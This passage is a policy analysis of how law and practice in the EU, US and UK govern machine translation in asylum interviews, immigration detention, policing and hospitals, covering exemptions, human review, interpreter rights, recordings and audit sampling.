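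Providers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt. They must write down the system's purpose, the exemption they rely on and why it applies, and show this record to a supervisory authority on request. That authority can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. An asylum office that commissions software and puts it into service under its own name is the provider, so it decides whether its own tool is exempt.

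None of this applies yet to the uses in Annex III. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. High-risk systems that public authorities already use by then have until August 2, 2030 to comply. The amendments did not change the preparatory exemption.

They did narrow the duty to register exempted systems in an EU database. The Commission had proposed in November 2025 to abolish that duty altogether. Providers must still identify themselves, name the system and describe its purpose, but they no longer have to summarise why they consider the system exempt or list the countries where it is available.

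For asylum and border control, the public wouldn't have seen those details anyway, because the Act puts such entries in a closed part of the database that only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can open. A refused applicant's lawyer therefore can't use the database to find out whether the office had translation software. The Commission encourages authorities that buy a system to check the database for an exemption, but an asylum office may be unable to do so.

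Whether or not a use counts as high-risk, organisations that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, considering the people on whom they use it. The 2026 amendments softened this duty as well, and an employer now need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Even so, an asylum office could meet the duty with an hour of training on when not to use a translation app, which is more than most of the British users in Vieira's survey had received.

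### Interpreter present or principal basis

The United States has no general AI law, but the White House budget office tells federal agencies how to manage the AI they use. Its memo M-24-10, from March 2024, listed uses that agencies had to presume were "rights-impacting". These included live machine interpretation without a competent interpreter present, if the conversation directly informed an agency's decision or action. They also included translating official communications to people whose responses would be legally binding.

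An agency that used AI in these ways had to assess the effects, test the system under realistic conditions and monitor it. Its chief AI officer could decide that a particular use didn't affect rights, or waive a requirement. The wording was easier to apply than the EU's. An official didn't need to understand the other language, because he could see whether an interpreter was present and usually knew whether he was about to act on the answers.

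In April 2025 the budget office replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. It has a single category, "high-impact", for AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. M-24-10 also used "principal basis" in its general definition, but its list gave a more concrete test for live interpretation. For high-impact systems, agencies had a year to arrange testing, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal.

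In almost any case, the parties can dispute whether a translation is a principal basis for a decision. An officer who refuses a claim can say that he relied on the applicant's statement and that the software only put it into English, while the applicant's lawyer can answer that the officer read only the English version.

The Department of Homeland Security's AI inventories classify translation tools in both ways. They list ICE's interview tool as high-impact, but list the tools for emails and phone contents as not affecting rights because a person reviews their output. If that person reads only English, they can check what the translation appears to mean but not whether it is accurate. The EU draft is stricter on this point, since the Commission says a provider cannot avoid the high-risk label simply by adding a human to the process.

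An inventory can also list only what an agency knows about and chooses to report, so it would not show a free app on an officer's own phone.

### "Noncritical" messages in immigration detention

ICE's revised detention standards, released on June 15, 2026, use another label: contractors may use machine translation for "noncritical communication." The standards govern the contractors and jails that hold about 60,000 people for the agency. Foley reports in the Associated Press article *ICE says relaxed detention standards 'reduce the burden' on contractors* that the category covers intake, grievances and conversations in the housing units, and that the standards also allow machine translation for informal interactions.

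*ICE's New Immigration Detention Center Guidelines Make Them Even More Dangerous*, a Common Dreams opinion piece strongly opposed to the standards, quotes ICE's definition of such messages as those "of moderate importance, urgency, or significance". Hidalgo reports the same definition in *ICE Eliminates Detainee Protections to Help Private Contractor*, a bulletin from the Texas legal aid group RAICES. So the category covers more than small talk and can include fairly urgent messages.

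The written rules have changed considerably. ICE's 2025 standards required facilities to provide interpretation and translation in all aspects of detention, explicitly including intake and disciplinary proceedings. ICE had also told the public that facilities must use bilingual staff or professional language services as needed.

ICE said it revised the standards to "reduce the burden on our detention operators". It wanted simpler rules, closer to those of the US Marshals Service, which holds federal defendants before trial. It also said it had weighed the operators' views alongside operational, legal and policy requirements. ICE gave these reasons for the whole revision, which also covered detainees' pay and medical transfers. ICE added that contractors must provide interpretation and translation at no cost to detainees. Global Refuge's *DHS updated detention standards fall short while funding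 increases*, which is otherwise critical, describes that as a small step in the right direction.

Homer Venters, the prison health specialist, supported his objection about grievances with the example of a patient whom staff have denied lifesaving care. He told Foley that the revision removes requirements for in-person and telephone interpretation. He also found it unclear whether facilities could now conduct health assessments through AI. The health assessments may matter more than the grievances. A translator can reread a grievance, but if a newly arrived man mentions his insulin and the intake officer's app omits it, there may be no record of what he said.

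Common Dreams objects that the standards require no human oversight of the translations, and that guards could blame the software whenever they fail to act on an urgent request. That excuse would be hard to disprove if the request was spoken.

### Sorting a message before reading it

ICE's rule allows officers to use machine translation only for noncritical messages. An officer who can't read a message will normally have the software translate it to find out how important it is, so his main evidence that the message is noncritical is the machine translation itself.

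Suppose a detainee writes in Spanish that she has been without her *tableta* for three days. The word can mean a pill or a tablet computer, and many detention centres lend out tablet computers for messages and films. The software correctly translates it as "tablet", and a bilingual annotator would mark no error. But the English word is just as ambiguous, so the officer thinks she means a computer and files the note with the complaints about broken equipment instead of treating it as urgent.

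How often this happens depends on two rates. If u is the share of messages that are urgent, and h is the share of urgent messages whose urgency disappears in translation, then out of N messages the officers will miss

N × u × h

If 5 percent of 1,000 grievances are urgent and translation hides the urgency in one out of ten of those, staff will miss five urgent grievances. These rates are made up, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. An interpreter is unlikely to see any of the five, because staff who follow the rule will call one only for messages that look urgent.

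The other labels have versions of this difficulty, some milder than others.

| Rule | What the label depends on | Can staff tell before translating? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The purpose the provider gives the system | Yes, but the purpose doesn't show how much a particular case will rest on the translation |
| M-24-10, live interpretation | Whether a competent interpreter is present and the conversation directly informs a decision | Usually |
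| M-25-21, general test | Whether the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Often only once they know what the person said |
| ICE's 2026 standards | How important, urgent or significant the communication is | Not reliably, if the message comes from a detainee |

The AI Act classifies a whole translation system in advance rather than each message. This is easier to administer, but it requires the provider to predict how much the translations will matter. The Commission predicts that transcripts of asylum interviews will have very little influence. That will be right for an applicant whose passport and party membership card settle her claim, but not for one who has only her own account. The office can't know which kind of case it has until somebody has understood what the applicant said.

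The difficulty is mostly with incoming messages. Before an officer translates his own message to a detainee, he knows whether it is trivial, such as the time of lunch, or important, such as the deadline for an appeal. He could therefore apply ICE's definition to his own words without much trouble. The definition fails for the detainee's words because he doesn't know what she said until he has the translation. Back-translation is also least useful for checking her words.

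A rule can get around the problem by classifying messages by channel rather than content. Every grievance and every health question at intake would count as critical, while directions to the laundry would not. Some messages would get more care than they needed. The detainee could also do some of the sorting herself by ticking a box for medical problems on a form printed in her language. US health-care rules, which require human review when a text is critical, likewise work better for a discharge sheet than for a patient's note, because the hospital wrote the sheet and knows what is in it.

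### What it would cost to regulate every use

Both governments would answer that they have to draw a line somewhere. The Commission's draft defends the short list in Annex III as a way to avoid "unnecessary regulatory burdens" for most AI systems, and ICE makes the same argument more bluntly when it refers to burdens on operators. If an officer had to call an interpreter before telling a man where the showers are, the officer would probably just point instead of making the call.

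Testing costs could also reduce the number of languages a provider offers. A translation system needs to be tested separately in each language, and each test costs roughly the same however many people in the asylum system speak that language. If the law made all asylum translation high-risk, a provider might drop Tigrinya as not worth the expense. Losing the system could be an improvement where a human interpreter would take over, but a night officer at a small border post may have nobody to call.

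Interpreters were often missing under the older American rules too. *Study* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) describes a report that found ICE was failing to provide the interpretation its own rules required. Legal service providers described clients whose health had worsened because the lack of a suitable interpreter delayed their treatment. According to the report, detainees who weren't fluent in English could hardly raise such problems on their own. For some of these people, a translation app would have been a clear improvement, even if it was poor by professional standards.

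So the cost argument is convincing for many uses, but how convincing depends on the use. If a human check costs c per message, the cost of finding one urgent message that the software has hidden is

c ÷ (u × h)

At 20 dollars a check and with the made-up rates above, finding one such grievance costs 4,000 dollars, a small price for learning that someone isn't getting heart medication. Among requests about haircuts and laundry, perhaps one in a thousand contains something urgent, and the software hides it in 2 percent of those. Finding one of these messages with the same check costs a million dollars, which nobody should pay. Better software lowers h and moves more uses into the second group, so a line that is right this year may be too strict in three years.

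By this reasoning, ICE should have classified the translation of grievances as high-risk, and the Commission probably should have done the same for interview transcripts, where a consequential error may send someone back to the people she fled. An officer could still read the machine translation of a grievance immediately, without waiting for an interpreter, and act on anything that seems urgent, as long as the translation is used only to move messages up the queue and a competent person reads the others within a day or so.

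Even that would achieve little if nobody acts on grievances, including those written in English. Romo (2026) reports in *Here's how the system to report problems in ICE detention has failed* that a review by the broadcaster NPR found the detention grievance system barely operational.

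## Interpreters, bilingual staff and human review as a check

Finding the urgent grievances in a pile of machine translations requires someone who knows both languages. An interpreter can replace the machine in a conversation, and a translator can compare its output with the original before anyone acts on it. Either could have caught the changed pronoun in the Pashto claim or the wrong verb in the Kansas traffic stop. But an agency with a free app has less reason to pay interpreters or translators unless the law requires it.

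### The right to an interpreter

The European Union's Directive 2010/64 gives criminal suspects one of the most detailed rights to interpretation and translation. States must provide interpretation without delay during police questioning and at every court hearing, and pay for it whatever the verdict. They must also translate essential documents, including any charge, judgment or decision to detain someone. The accused can complain if the interpretation or translation is too poor for a fair trial.

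The directive dates from 2010 and doesn't mention machine translation. It lets interpreters work by telephone, video or internet unless fairness requires them to be in the room, a provision that assumes a human interpreter. For documents, it sets a quality standard but doesn't prescribe a method, so police could run a charge sheet through translation software and argue that the result is good enough. The accused would have trouble contesting this without a bilingual lawyer.

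States must also "endeavour" to set up registers of qualified interpreters and translators, which is a weak duty. *Directive 2010/64/EU on translation and interpretation services in criminal proceedings*, an article about Germany, Poland and Spain, calls the directive's implementation disheartening and notes that some people fear standards have fallen since it took effect.

The EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation, which has applied since June 2026, gives asylum applicants a separate right to an interpreter. The state must pay for one when an applicant registers and lodges her claim and at her interview, if she and the officials can't otherwise communicate properly. The criminal directive covers people only from the moment they learn that they are suspects, so it doesn't cover an earlier roadside conversation.

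US courts have derived a right to an interpreter from the constitutional guarantees of a fair trial and due process, as the linguist and court interpreter Carol Rose Little explains in *The Constitution promises an interpreter for fair trials*. Outside the courtroom, the main source of language rights is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids recipients of federal money from discriminating by race, color or national origin. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), a case about Chinese-speaking pupils in San Francisco, the Supreme Court read Title VI as requiring language help. Title VI binds hospitals, state courts and local police forces that take federal grants, but not federal agencies such as ICE. In 2000, President Clinton issued Executive Order 13166, directing federal agencies to work out how people with limited English could use their services.

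### What changed in 2025

On March 1, 2025, President Trump made English the official language and revoked Clinton's order. Agencies could keep their services in other languages, but some cut them quickly. Within two weeks, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14224 "Designating English as the Official Language of the United States"*, the government had reportedly cancelled a contract for translating calls to the immigration services. Under forthcoming guidance, staff were to end a call if they weren't fluent in the caller's language.

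Attorney General Pam Bondi told agencies how to carry out the order in a July 14 Department of Justice memo, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025). She asked them to consider which programmes might work better in English only, and to spend any savings on teaching English. For the remaining translation, she encouraged "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to save costs. The memo neither explains what responsible use would involve nor requires a person to review the output.

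The government's own guide, *Introduction to translation technology*, is much stricter. It tells agencies not to rely solely on machine translation and to have a competent human translator check everything, according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025). The Justice Department did not comment to Nextgov on how agencies should handle the risks. The guide also refers readers to LEP.gov for more help, but the department suspended that site in July 2025, according to its notice *Limited English Proficiency* (2025).

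Bondi did ask for accurate translation in one case, when an agency considers a service in another language "mission critical". The agency should then also add a note that the English version is authoritative. This note protects the agency more than the reader, because if the Spanish version of a letter gives the wrong deadline, the English date still applies, even for someone who can't read English.

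The memo's legal section may matter more than its advice on technology. The department will no longer rely on disparate impact, the theory that a policy can be discriminatory because of its effects, even unintended ones. Suppose a county jail replaces its telephone interpreters with an app that works well in Spanish and badly in Mam. Under the old theory, the department could object that Mam speakers had lost access to medical care. Now it would have to show that the jail meant to disadvantage people because of their national origin, and it probably couldn't if the jail only wanted to save money. Mam speakers can't sue under the disparate-impact rules themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't.

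Title VI itself has not changed. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* stresses that the order and memo apply only to federal agencies and do not change the duties of grant recipients. But those recipients have less official advice on their duties. The Justice Department withdrew its main guidance for them in April 2025. *Crece la incertidumbre para millones de inmigrantes* (Quintero Bonilla, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security withdrew its own in July 2026.

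Bondi promised new guidance for public comment within 180 days, or by about January 10, 2026. The department did not publish a further memo until November 2026, and comments are open until January 11, 2027 (Williams, 2026, *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language for Federal Agency*).

### A hospital rule that requires a reviewer

American health care has the clearest rule on human review. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (45 CFR 92.201), a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any of these conditions holds:

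- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

The rule covers health programmes that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals. An earlier version from the health department, HHS, similarly required a qualified translator to review the output "for accuracy" and edit it as needed, according to Slator's *US endorses post edited machine translation Obamacare rules*. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that when HHS proposed the present wording, it cited a literature review that had found error rates too high for actual use in every study. Current systems make fewer errors than those studies found, at least in Spanish. The rule doesn't depend on those studies, though, because an error in a discharge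 sheet can harm a patient even if such errors have become rare.

Its treatment of speech is less clear. The review requirement refers to an "underlying text", and Mondaq's *AI in healthcare translation and interpretive services* finds that the rules don't clearly include or exclude AI. But hospitals must offer a qualified interpreter whenever the rules require interpretation, and that interpreter must have proven language skills and follow professional ethics. An app can't follow professional ethics, however well it translates, so a hospital that offers only an app for a conversation about surgery is probably breaking the rule.

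The part on emergencies is the most useful for police and border work. If a patient is in immediate danger and no qualified interpreter is available, staff may temporarily rely on an unqualified adult or even a child. When a qualified interpreter arrives, they must confirm or supplement what that person said. Similarly, a border officer could immediately use an app to ask a collapsed man about his medication, then have an interpreter go over the answers by telephone an hour later.

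The rule was still in the federal code on July 20, 2026. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that in October HHS stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI. The review duty doesn't depend on disparate impact, so a hospital that skips the review breaks the rule whether or not any group fares worse. It is unclear whether HHS will enforce the rule.

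### When the alternative is nobody

The best argument for machine translation is that it could help the callers whom immigration staff were to cut off. Even an app that made a serious error in one of every ten calls would have been much better for them than being cut off. Michael Boyce, who used to run the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, told Nextgov that not using such tools also creates risks.

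Some languages have hardly any interpreters. The more than 30 Mayan languages have about seven million speakers in total, and a speaker of Ch'ol can't understand Mam, as Little explains. US federal courts currently offer their interpreter certification exam only in Spanish. A hearing in Mam may need two interpreters, one between Mam and Spanish and another between Spanish and English, and either can make a mistake that the other can't detect.

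Nobody knows how large the shortage is, because neither ICE nor the border agency tracks Indigenous languages. Officials usually record people who speak these languages as Hispanic or Spanish-speaking. If a Mam speaker is recorded as a Spanish speaker, the agency will assume that a Spanish interpreter can serve him.

In practice, the alternative to a translation app is often a relative. A woman who has to describe a rape through her 12-year-old son, or her husband's violence through her husband, may leave it out. An app may mistranslate her, but it lets her answer without going through someone who lives with her and has a stake in what she says.

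How much an app helps depends on what it replaces. In an invented example, an interpreter is available for 60 of every 100 conversations and makes a consequential error in 5 percent of those 60. An app makes such an error in 15 percent of the conversations it translates, and a conversation with no help always fails.

| Policy | Conversations that go wrong, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Interpreter or nothing | 43 |
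| App for everyone | 15 |
| Interpreter if available, otherwise the app | 9 |
| The same, once interpreters are available for only 10 | 14 |

The third policy is the best, and most agencies would say they follow it. The last row shows what it could become. Once the app covers every gap, a manager can cut the interpreting budget without seeing any conversation fail, and the agency gradually comes to use the app for everyone. The table also slightly undervalues the first policy, since everybody can see the failure when a conversation never takes place.

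### How often interpreters get it wrong

Human interpreters make many errors. In a 2012 study, Glenn Flores and colleagues found 1,884 errors, or about 33 a visit, in recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. The share of errors that could have affected the child's care was 12 percent with professional interpreters, 22 percent with untrained ones such as relatives, and 20 percent with no interpreter.

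Training made the biggest difference. Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of it made a median of 12 errors per visit, 2 percent of them potentially harmful. Those with less training made a median of 33, 12 percent of them potentially harmful. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of about one potentially harmful error every four visits for the first group and four per visit for the second. Years of experience didn't have the same effect. Using an interpreter can therefore provide very different levels of protection, depending on the interpreter's training.

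These figures can't be compared directly with the 2019 test in which 2 percent of Google Translate's Spanish sentences carried a risk of significant harm. That 2 percent is a share of all sentences, whereas the interpreter figures are shares of errors. The software also translated tidy written instructions, while the interpreters worked with worried parents in a noisy ward.

Ryan Brewster and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2024 by giving the same pediatric discharge instructions to professional translators, Google Translate and ChatGPT. The software did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese but worse in Haitian Creole. Both systems now have newer versions. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for spoken asylum interviews. It would need to test interpreters and software on the same conversations, in the same languages, and count their errors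 the same way.

Interpreters can also produce the false contradictions that make machine translation dangerous in asylum cases. Little describes a Mam speaker who told a US judge about an injury from domestic abuse. One interpreter translated the injured part as "heel" and a later one as "ankle". Mam has one word for both, but the judge thought she was changing her story and ordered her removal. Neither interpreter had mistranslated the word. An app might have done better, since it would probably have chosen the same English word both times.

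Some interpreters work in the wrong language. Little twice met defendants whom others suspected of having learning disabilities, when in fact the defendants didn't know the language their interpreters were speaking. In Texas in 2022, a speaker of Northern Tepehuan, an Indigenous Mexican language, received a two-year sentence although he hadn't understood the proceedings. Even a certificate in the right language may not guarantee accuracy. Court reporters have to transcribe with at least 95 percent accuracy, but more than two dozen of them in Philadelphia got fewer than 60 percent of the sentences right when researchers tested them on African American English.

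An agency could therefore reasonably prefer a well-tested app to an untrained relative and perhaps, in a well-supported language, to a poor interpreter. But a trained interpreter has an advantage that error rates don't capture, because she can stop and say that a word means both heel and ankle, or that a man isn't speaking Spanish.

### How review turns into approval

Human review often fails to add a translator's judgement to the machine's speed. A reviewer who reads only the English version is proofreading, which can make translation errors harder to notice. An editor who knows no Spanish might correct the Pennsylvania driver's "My boyfriend is a trailer" to "My boyfriend has a trailer", which would still be wrong but would no longer look like a mistake.

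A bilingual reviewer needs enough time as well as access to the original. Reading a 4,000-word interview transcript and a translation of about the same length once each takes about 34 minutes at 238 words a minute, the average speed for English non-fiction in Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading research. Comparing sentences and looking up village names takes longer. If her employer allows half an hour per file, she can't do the job. She will probably read the English, glance at the original where something seems odd, and sign.

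Good software also makes the reviewer's work harder by making errors rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did, because they had got used to answering no. A reviewer who has approved 300 correct sentences in a row likewise has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. Finding a wrong verb is a different task from spotting a tool, though, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

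Correcting a machine's draft may also leave a translator too close to it. In the 2026 test that Kanojia and colleagues analysed, human translation from scratch ranked above human correction of machine output, though the ranking was approximate. A translator who starts from the original has to work out for herself who was in the house that night, while a reviewer has already read "we" in the draft and may accept it.

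As a partial remedy for lapses in attention, airport security software inserts fake weapons into some X-ray images. This keeps screeners alert and shows their managers how many of the fakes they catch. An agency could similarly plant errors in a few translations, such as changing "cousin" to "brother", and count how many the reviewers correct. It would have to remove the planted errors reliably afterwards. If reviewers caught only half of them, the agency would know that their approval was less reliable than it had assumed, and that they might need more time.

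### ICE swaps Spanish lessons for technology

Staff who speak the language can notice a translation error even when nobody has assigned them to look for one. ICE gave up some of this protection in 2025, when it dropped a five-week Spanish course for new recruits to its deportation branch. The Intercept's *ICE Removes Spanish-Language Training Requirement for New Recruits* reports that ICE's parent department confirmed the change. Tricia McLaughlin, a spokesperson, said ICE had replaced the course with "a more robust translation service for all officers" and argued that technology would save money and help officers talk to people from many more countries.

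That argument has some force, since a Spanish course doesn't help recruits talk to a Mandarin speaker. But McLaughlin didn't answer when The Intercept asked which technology would replace the course. The department had a $5.1 million contract with Axon for body cameras, and Axon advertises a translation function in its latest model, but the article doesn't show that this was the replacement. If recruits start work before the equipment arrives, they will have neither Spanish training nor a translation device. Scott Shuchart, a former ICE assistant director, objected to relying on commercial tools that nobody had tested in law enforcement for life-and-death encounters.

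ICE's five-week Spanish course was never a strong safeguard. The State Department gives its diplomats about 30 weeks to learn Spanish for professional use, so a recruit with five weeks knew roughly as much as the museum visitors who spotted awkward English but missed wrong meanings. ICE also had no Spanish requirement from 2003 to 2007. A 2007 memo emphasized speaking and listening, but by 2016 ICE had shifted the emphasis to grammar and the ability to arrest someone and fill in the paperwork.

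Even a little Spanish can be enough for an officer to realize that he needs help, though, because he has a fair chance of hearing that someone is struggling with the language. In October 2025, ICE officers in Oregon arrested two Guatemalan farmworkers who spoke Mam, no English and very little Spanish. According to the man's sworn declaration, he tried to tell an officer this but got no interpreter, and the two signed papers they didn't understand. Little recounts that in January 2026 a federal judge called the agents' actions "reckless and erroneous". An officer who knows no Spanish and relies on a device set to Spanish may get a few odd English sentences and conclude that the speaker is being evasive.

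Language skills also take longer to rebuild than to cut. An agency can replace a language course with a translation app in about a month, but if it later needs bilingual officers, it will have to recruit or train them, and the colleagues who could have judged the candidates' Spanish may have left by then. ICE still has its telephone interpreters, who are a better check than five weeks of lessons were, provided that officers wearing a translation device remember to call them.

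## Records, sampling, complaints and appeals as checks

An officer who trusts his translation device has no reason to call an interpreter. Other checks can start even if he has no doubts, and most work whether or not anyone thinks of the device as AI. They happen after the conversation, sometimes years later, and usually require someone to compare the English with the original words.

| Check | What sets it off | Who has to act | What it needs | How it fails |
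|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source record | A rule that staff record every interview | The officer who starts the recording | Storage that outlasts any appeal | The rule doesn't cover the conversation, or nobody replays it |
| Sampling audit | A random draw on a set date | A bilingual reviewer | A list to draw from and the original words | The list leaves out apps on private phones |
| Asking about a contradiction | Two accounts differ | The interviewing officer | A competent interpreter | The officer decides without asking |
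| Complaint | The person affected suspects an error | That person, then an investigator | Access to the translation and a staffed office | She never sees the translation |
| Appeal | A refusal or a conviction | That person and her lawyer | The original words and someone to read them | Everyone involved reads only the English |
| Notice | A rule that the agency must give one | The agency | Her own language and a way to object | It mentions software but doesn't show her the translation |
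| Incident database or press report | Someone tells an outsider | An editor or reporter | A witness who knows both languages | Most errors have no such witness |

### Keeping the original words

If an agency keeps a recording, a translator in 2030 can check an applicant's answer from 2026 about as well as someone who was in the room, and can replay it. A newer translation system could also retranslate old recordings and pick out the answers where its English differs most from the file, to show the translator where to start. Without a recording or a text in the applicant's language, the English in the file is the only record of what the applicant said, and she has to dispute it from memory.

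EU rules in force since June 2026 require asylum offices to make an audio recording of every personal interview. EUAA's non-binding *Practical Guide on the Audio Recording of Personal Interviews* (2025) explains that the recording has to include the applicant's own words, the interpreter's version and the silences, so that anyone who later doubts the translation can check it. The applicant can't opt out. If the equipment fails, the interview should not go ahead, and if the office loses the file before the applicant has confirmed the written record, it should interview her again. The agency also suggests adding time markers, which would let a translator go straight to a disputed answer.

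The duty to record covers the interviews at which EU law already entitles applicants to a human interpreter. It doesn't cover registration or screening interviews, where an officer is more likely to use a translation app. A screening officer can therefore write down a mistranslated answer that later contradicts the recorded interview, and only the interview can be checked against a recording. Deaf applicants have a similar problem even at the interview, because the audio captures only what the sign language interpreter says aloud. The EUAA recommends telling them how important it is to check the written record.

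In the UK, Home Office guidance requires caseworkers to record asylum interviews and to reschedule if they have no approved way of doing so. In prisons that ban electronic devices, they may write everything by hand instead. The claimant gets a transcript, within seven days where possible, but gets the audio only if she asks for it. The government's public page, *Claim asylum in the UK*, says she will receive a copy of the recording, so she may wait for it instead of asking. *Asylum interviews in the UK*, a University of Birmingham pilot study, reports that some transcripts are the caseworker's notes rather than a full record.

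The transcript is in English, so a claimant who knows no English needs it translated before she can correct it. Caseworkers may read it over with her only in exceptional circumstances and must refuse any request to play the recording back. If she has no adviser, she may well use an app to translate it. She is also not allowed to make her own recording. According to older Home Office guidance, the Court of Appeal ruled in the *Dirshe* case in 2005 that an earlier ban on applicants' recordings was unlawful because legal aid no longer paid for representatives to attend interviews. The official recording is now supposed to make applicants' own recordings unnecessary.

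Another British rule may do more to catch machine translation errors, although it doesn't mention machines. If a claimant has submitted a written statement, the caseworker must ask her who wrote it and whether she has read and understood it. If she says nobody has read it back to her in full in a language she understands, the interview should stop until her adviser has clarified the matter, even if she signed the statement. Reading the full statement back in Pashto would probably have exposed the "we" in the American case. But the rule depends on a nervous claimant admitting at the start of her interview that she doesn't know what she signed.

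Police rules are patchier. The EU's Directive 2010/64 requires authorities to note that an interpreter helped at an interview, but not to keep what the suspect said in her own language. No US federal law requires local police to record traffic stops, so states and departments set their own rules. In Illinois, police who wear body cameras must normally keep the footage for 90 days and then destroy it unless someone has flagged it, for example because of an arrest or a complaint. A mistranslation that nobody noticed would not give anyone a reason to flag the recording.

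In federal criminal cases, defendants can ask prosecutors for any relevant recording of their own statements. That is partly why the dashboard-camera footage in the search cases came to light. A driver the police let go has no such case and usually no lawyer to ask for the footage.

### Drawing files at random

A recording helps catch errors only if someone listens to it. In a sampling audit, an agency picks translations at random and has a competent person compare each one with the original. These audits follow a schedule, so they take place whether or not anybody suspects an error.

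Asylum offices already sample their decisions. EIN, a British immigration law service, reports that the UK's National Audit Office found significant or fail errors in 42 percent of sampled asylum decisions in the year to May 2025. But an assessor who checks an English refusal letter against an English transcript will find the two consistent if both contain the same mistranslation. The assessor can find the mistranslation only if the sample includes the audio and they know the applicant's language.

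*Asylum Interviews in the UK* (2026) reports an audit by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, which observed interviews, read files and talked to staff in late 2024 and early 2025. It found problems with interpreting in half of the interviews it observed, according to EIN's *UNHCR publishes audit of Home Office asylum interviews, calls for improvements*. Some interpreters summarised answers instead of translating them in full, or had their own exchanges with the applicant. The audit shows that outsiders who look at ordinary interviews can find problems that the officials running them had let pass, though it isn't evidence about machine translation because the interpreters were human. The Home Office accepted seven of the ten recommendations in full and three in part, including the one on training for interpreters.

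An agency that wants to audit machine translation first has to know where its staff use it. A list of official tools would omit the free apps on officers' phones, but sampling case files would reveal much of that use. In each file, the reviewer would look for every statement made in another language, ask how it was translated into English, and compare the translation with the original. Files without an original couldn't be checked, but counting them would show the agency how much of its translation can't be corrected later.

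### Britain's summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool is a good comparison for machine translation because specialists at the Home Office have counted its errors. The tool condenses an English interview transcript for the caseworker who decides the claim. Like mistranslations, its errors can read smoothly while changing what the applicant said.

In the pilot, specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). After the tool went to all caseworkers in April 2026, the specialists checked only some summaries. Illingworth reports that they had examined 203 by July, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. The other 19 are unexplained. The failure rate of 22 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval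 of roughly 17 to 28 percent, provided the specialists chose the summaries at random. If they picked difficult cases, the true rate could be lower.

In a second review of summaries that had failed or raised a question, 30 of 56 failed, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Those 30 are 15 percent of the original sample. Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9 percent, though the specialists may have applied different standards. Under the current standards, a summary fails if it is useless as an overview of the case or scores badly on factual consistency. Leaving out the most important facts lowers a separate relevance score, which can't make a summary fail. Omissions are the errors a claimant could most easily spot, but claimants never see the summaries.

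The Open Rights Group criticises the Home Office for checking only about 0.3 percent of the summaries. The Home Office hasn't published the total, so that percentage is an estimate that assumes one summary for each of the roughly 70,000 cases the department would handle in four months. Checking 203 random summaries measures the failure rate almost as precisely for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000, but the small share matters for the people concerned. If the sample was representative, caseworkers received between 10,000 and 15,000 faulty summaries, and the specialists identified 45 of them.

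Caseworkers could also report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. On the same estimates, that is fewer than one report for every thousand faulty summaries. Some caseworkers may have noticed a mistake and relied on the transcript without reporting it. But the caseworkers could read both documents in their own language and had been asked to report problems. An officer using a translation from Dari can't compare it with the original, so an inbox for translation errors would probably receive even fewer reports.

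The Home Office responds that people decide the claims. In *Asylum*, a reply to a parliamentary question, Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, stated that caseworkers must read all the evidence and can't use the tool to decide a claim, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document. The pilot evaluation found similar decision quality with and without the tool, and none of the faulty decisions appeared to be connected with it. The department has also promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

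If caseworkers do read the whole transcript, a bad summary should do limited harm. Illingworth doubts that they do, because the tool's main measured benefit was getting them through transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32 percent. Users in the pilot gave a more innocent explanation, that the summary refreshed their memory and told them what the claim was about. The pilot was small and relied on caseworkers' own reports, so it can't show which explanation is right. Either way, the Home Office's defence would be weaker for machine translation. A caseworker who distrusts a summary can check the transcript, but checking a machine-translated transcript would require the audio and someone who understands the language.

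### How many checks are enough

Suppose a reviewer checks n random translations and finds no consequential errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. She can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below p once this chance has fallen to 5 percent, which requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p

| To show that the error rate is below | Random checks needed, all without an error |
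|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

About 300 checks that find no errors are therefore enough to support the claim that the error rate is below 1 percent. If she finds one error, she needs 473 checks to support the same claim. These figures also assume that she notices every error. If she catches only four in five, a share an agency could estimate by planting errors, 300 checks that find no errors show only that the rate is below about 1.25 percent.

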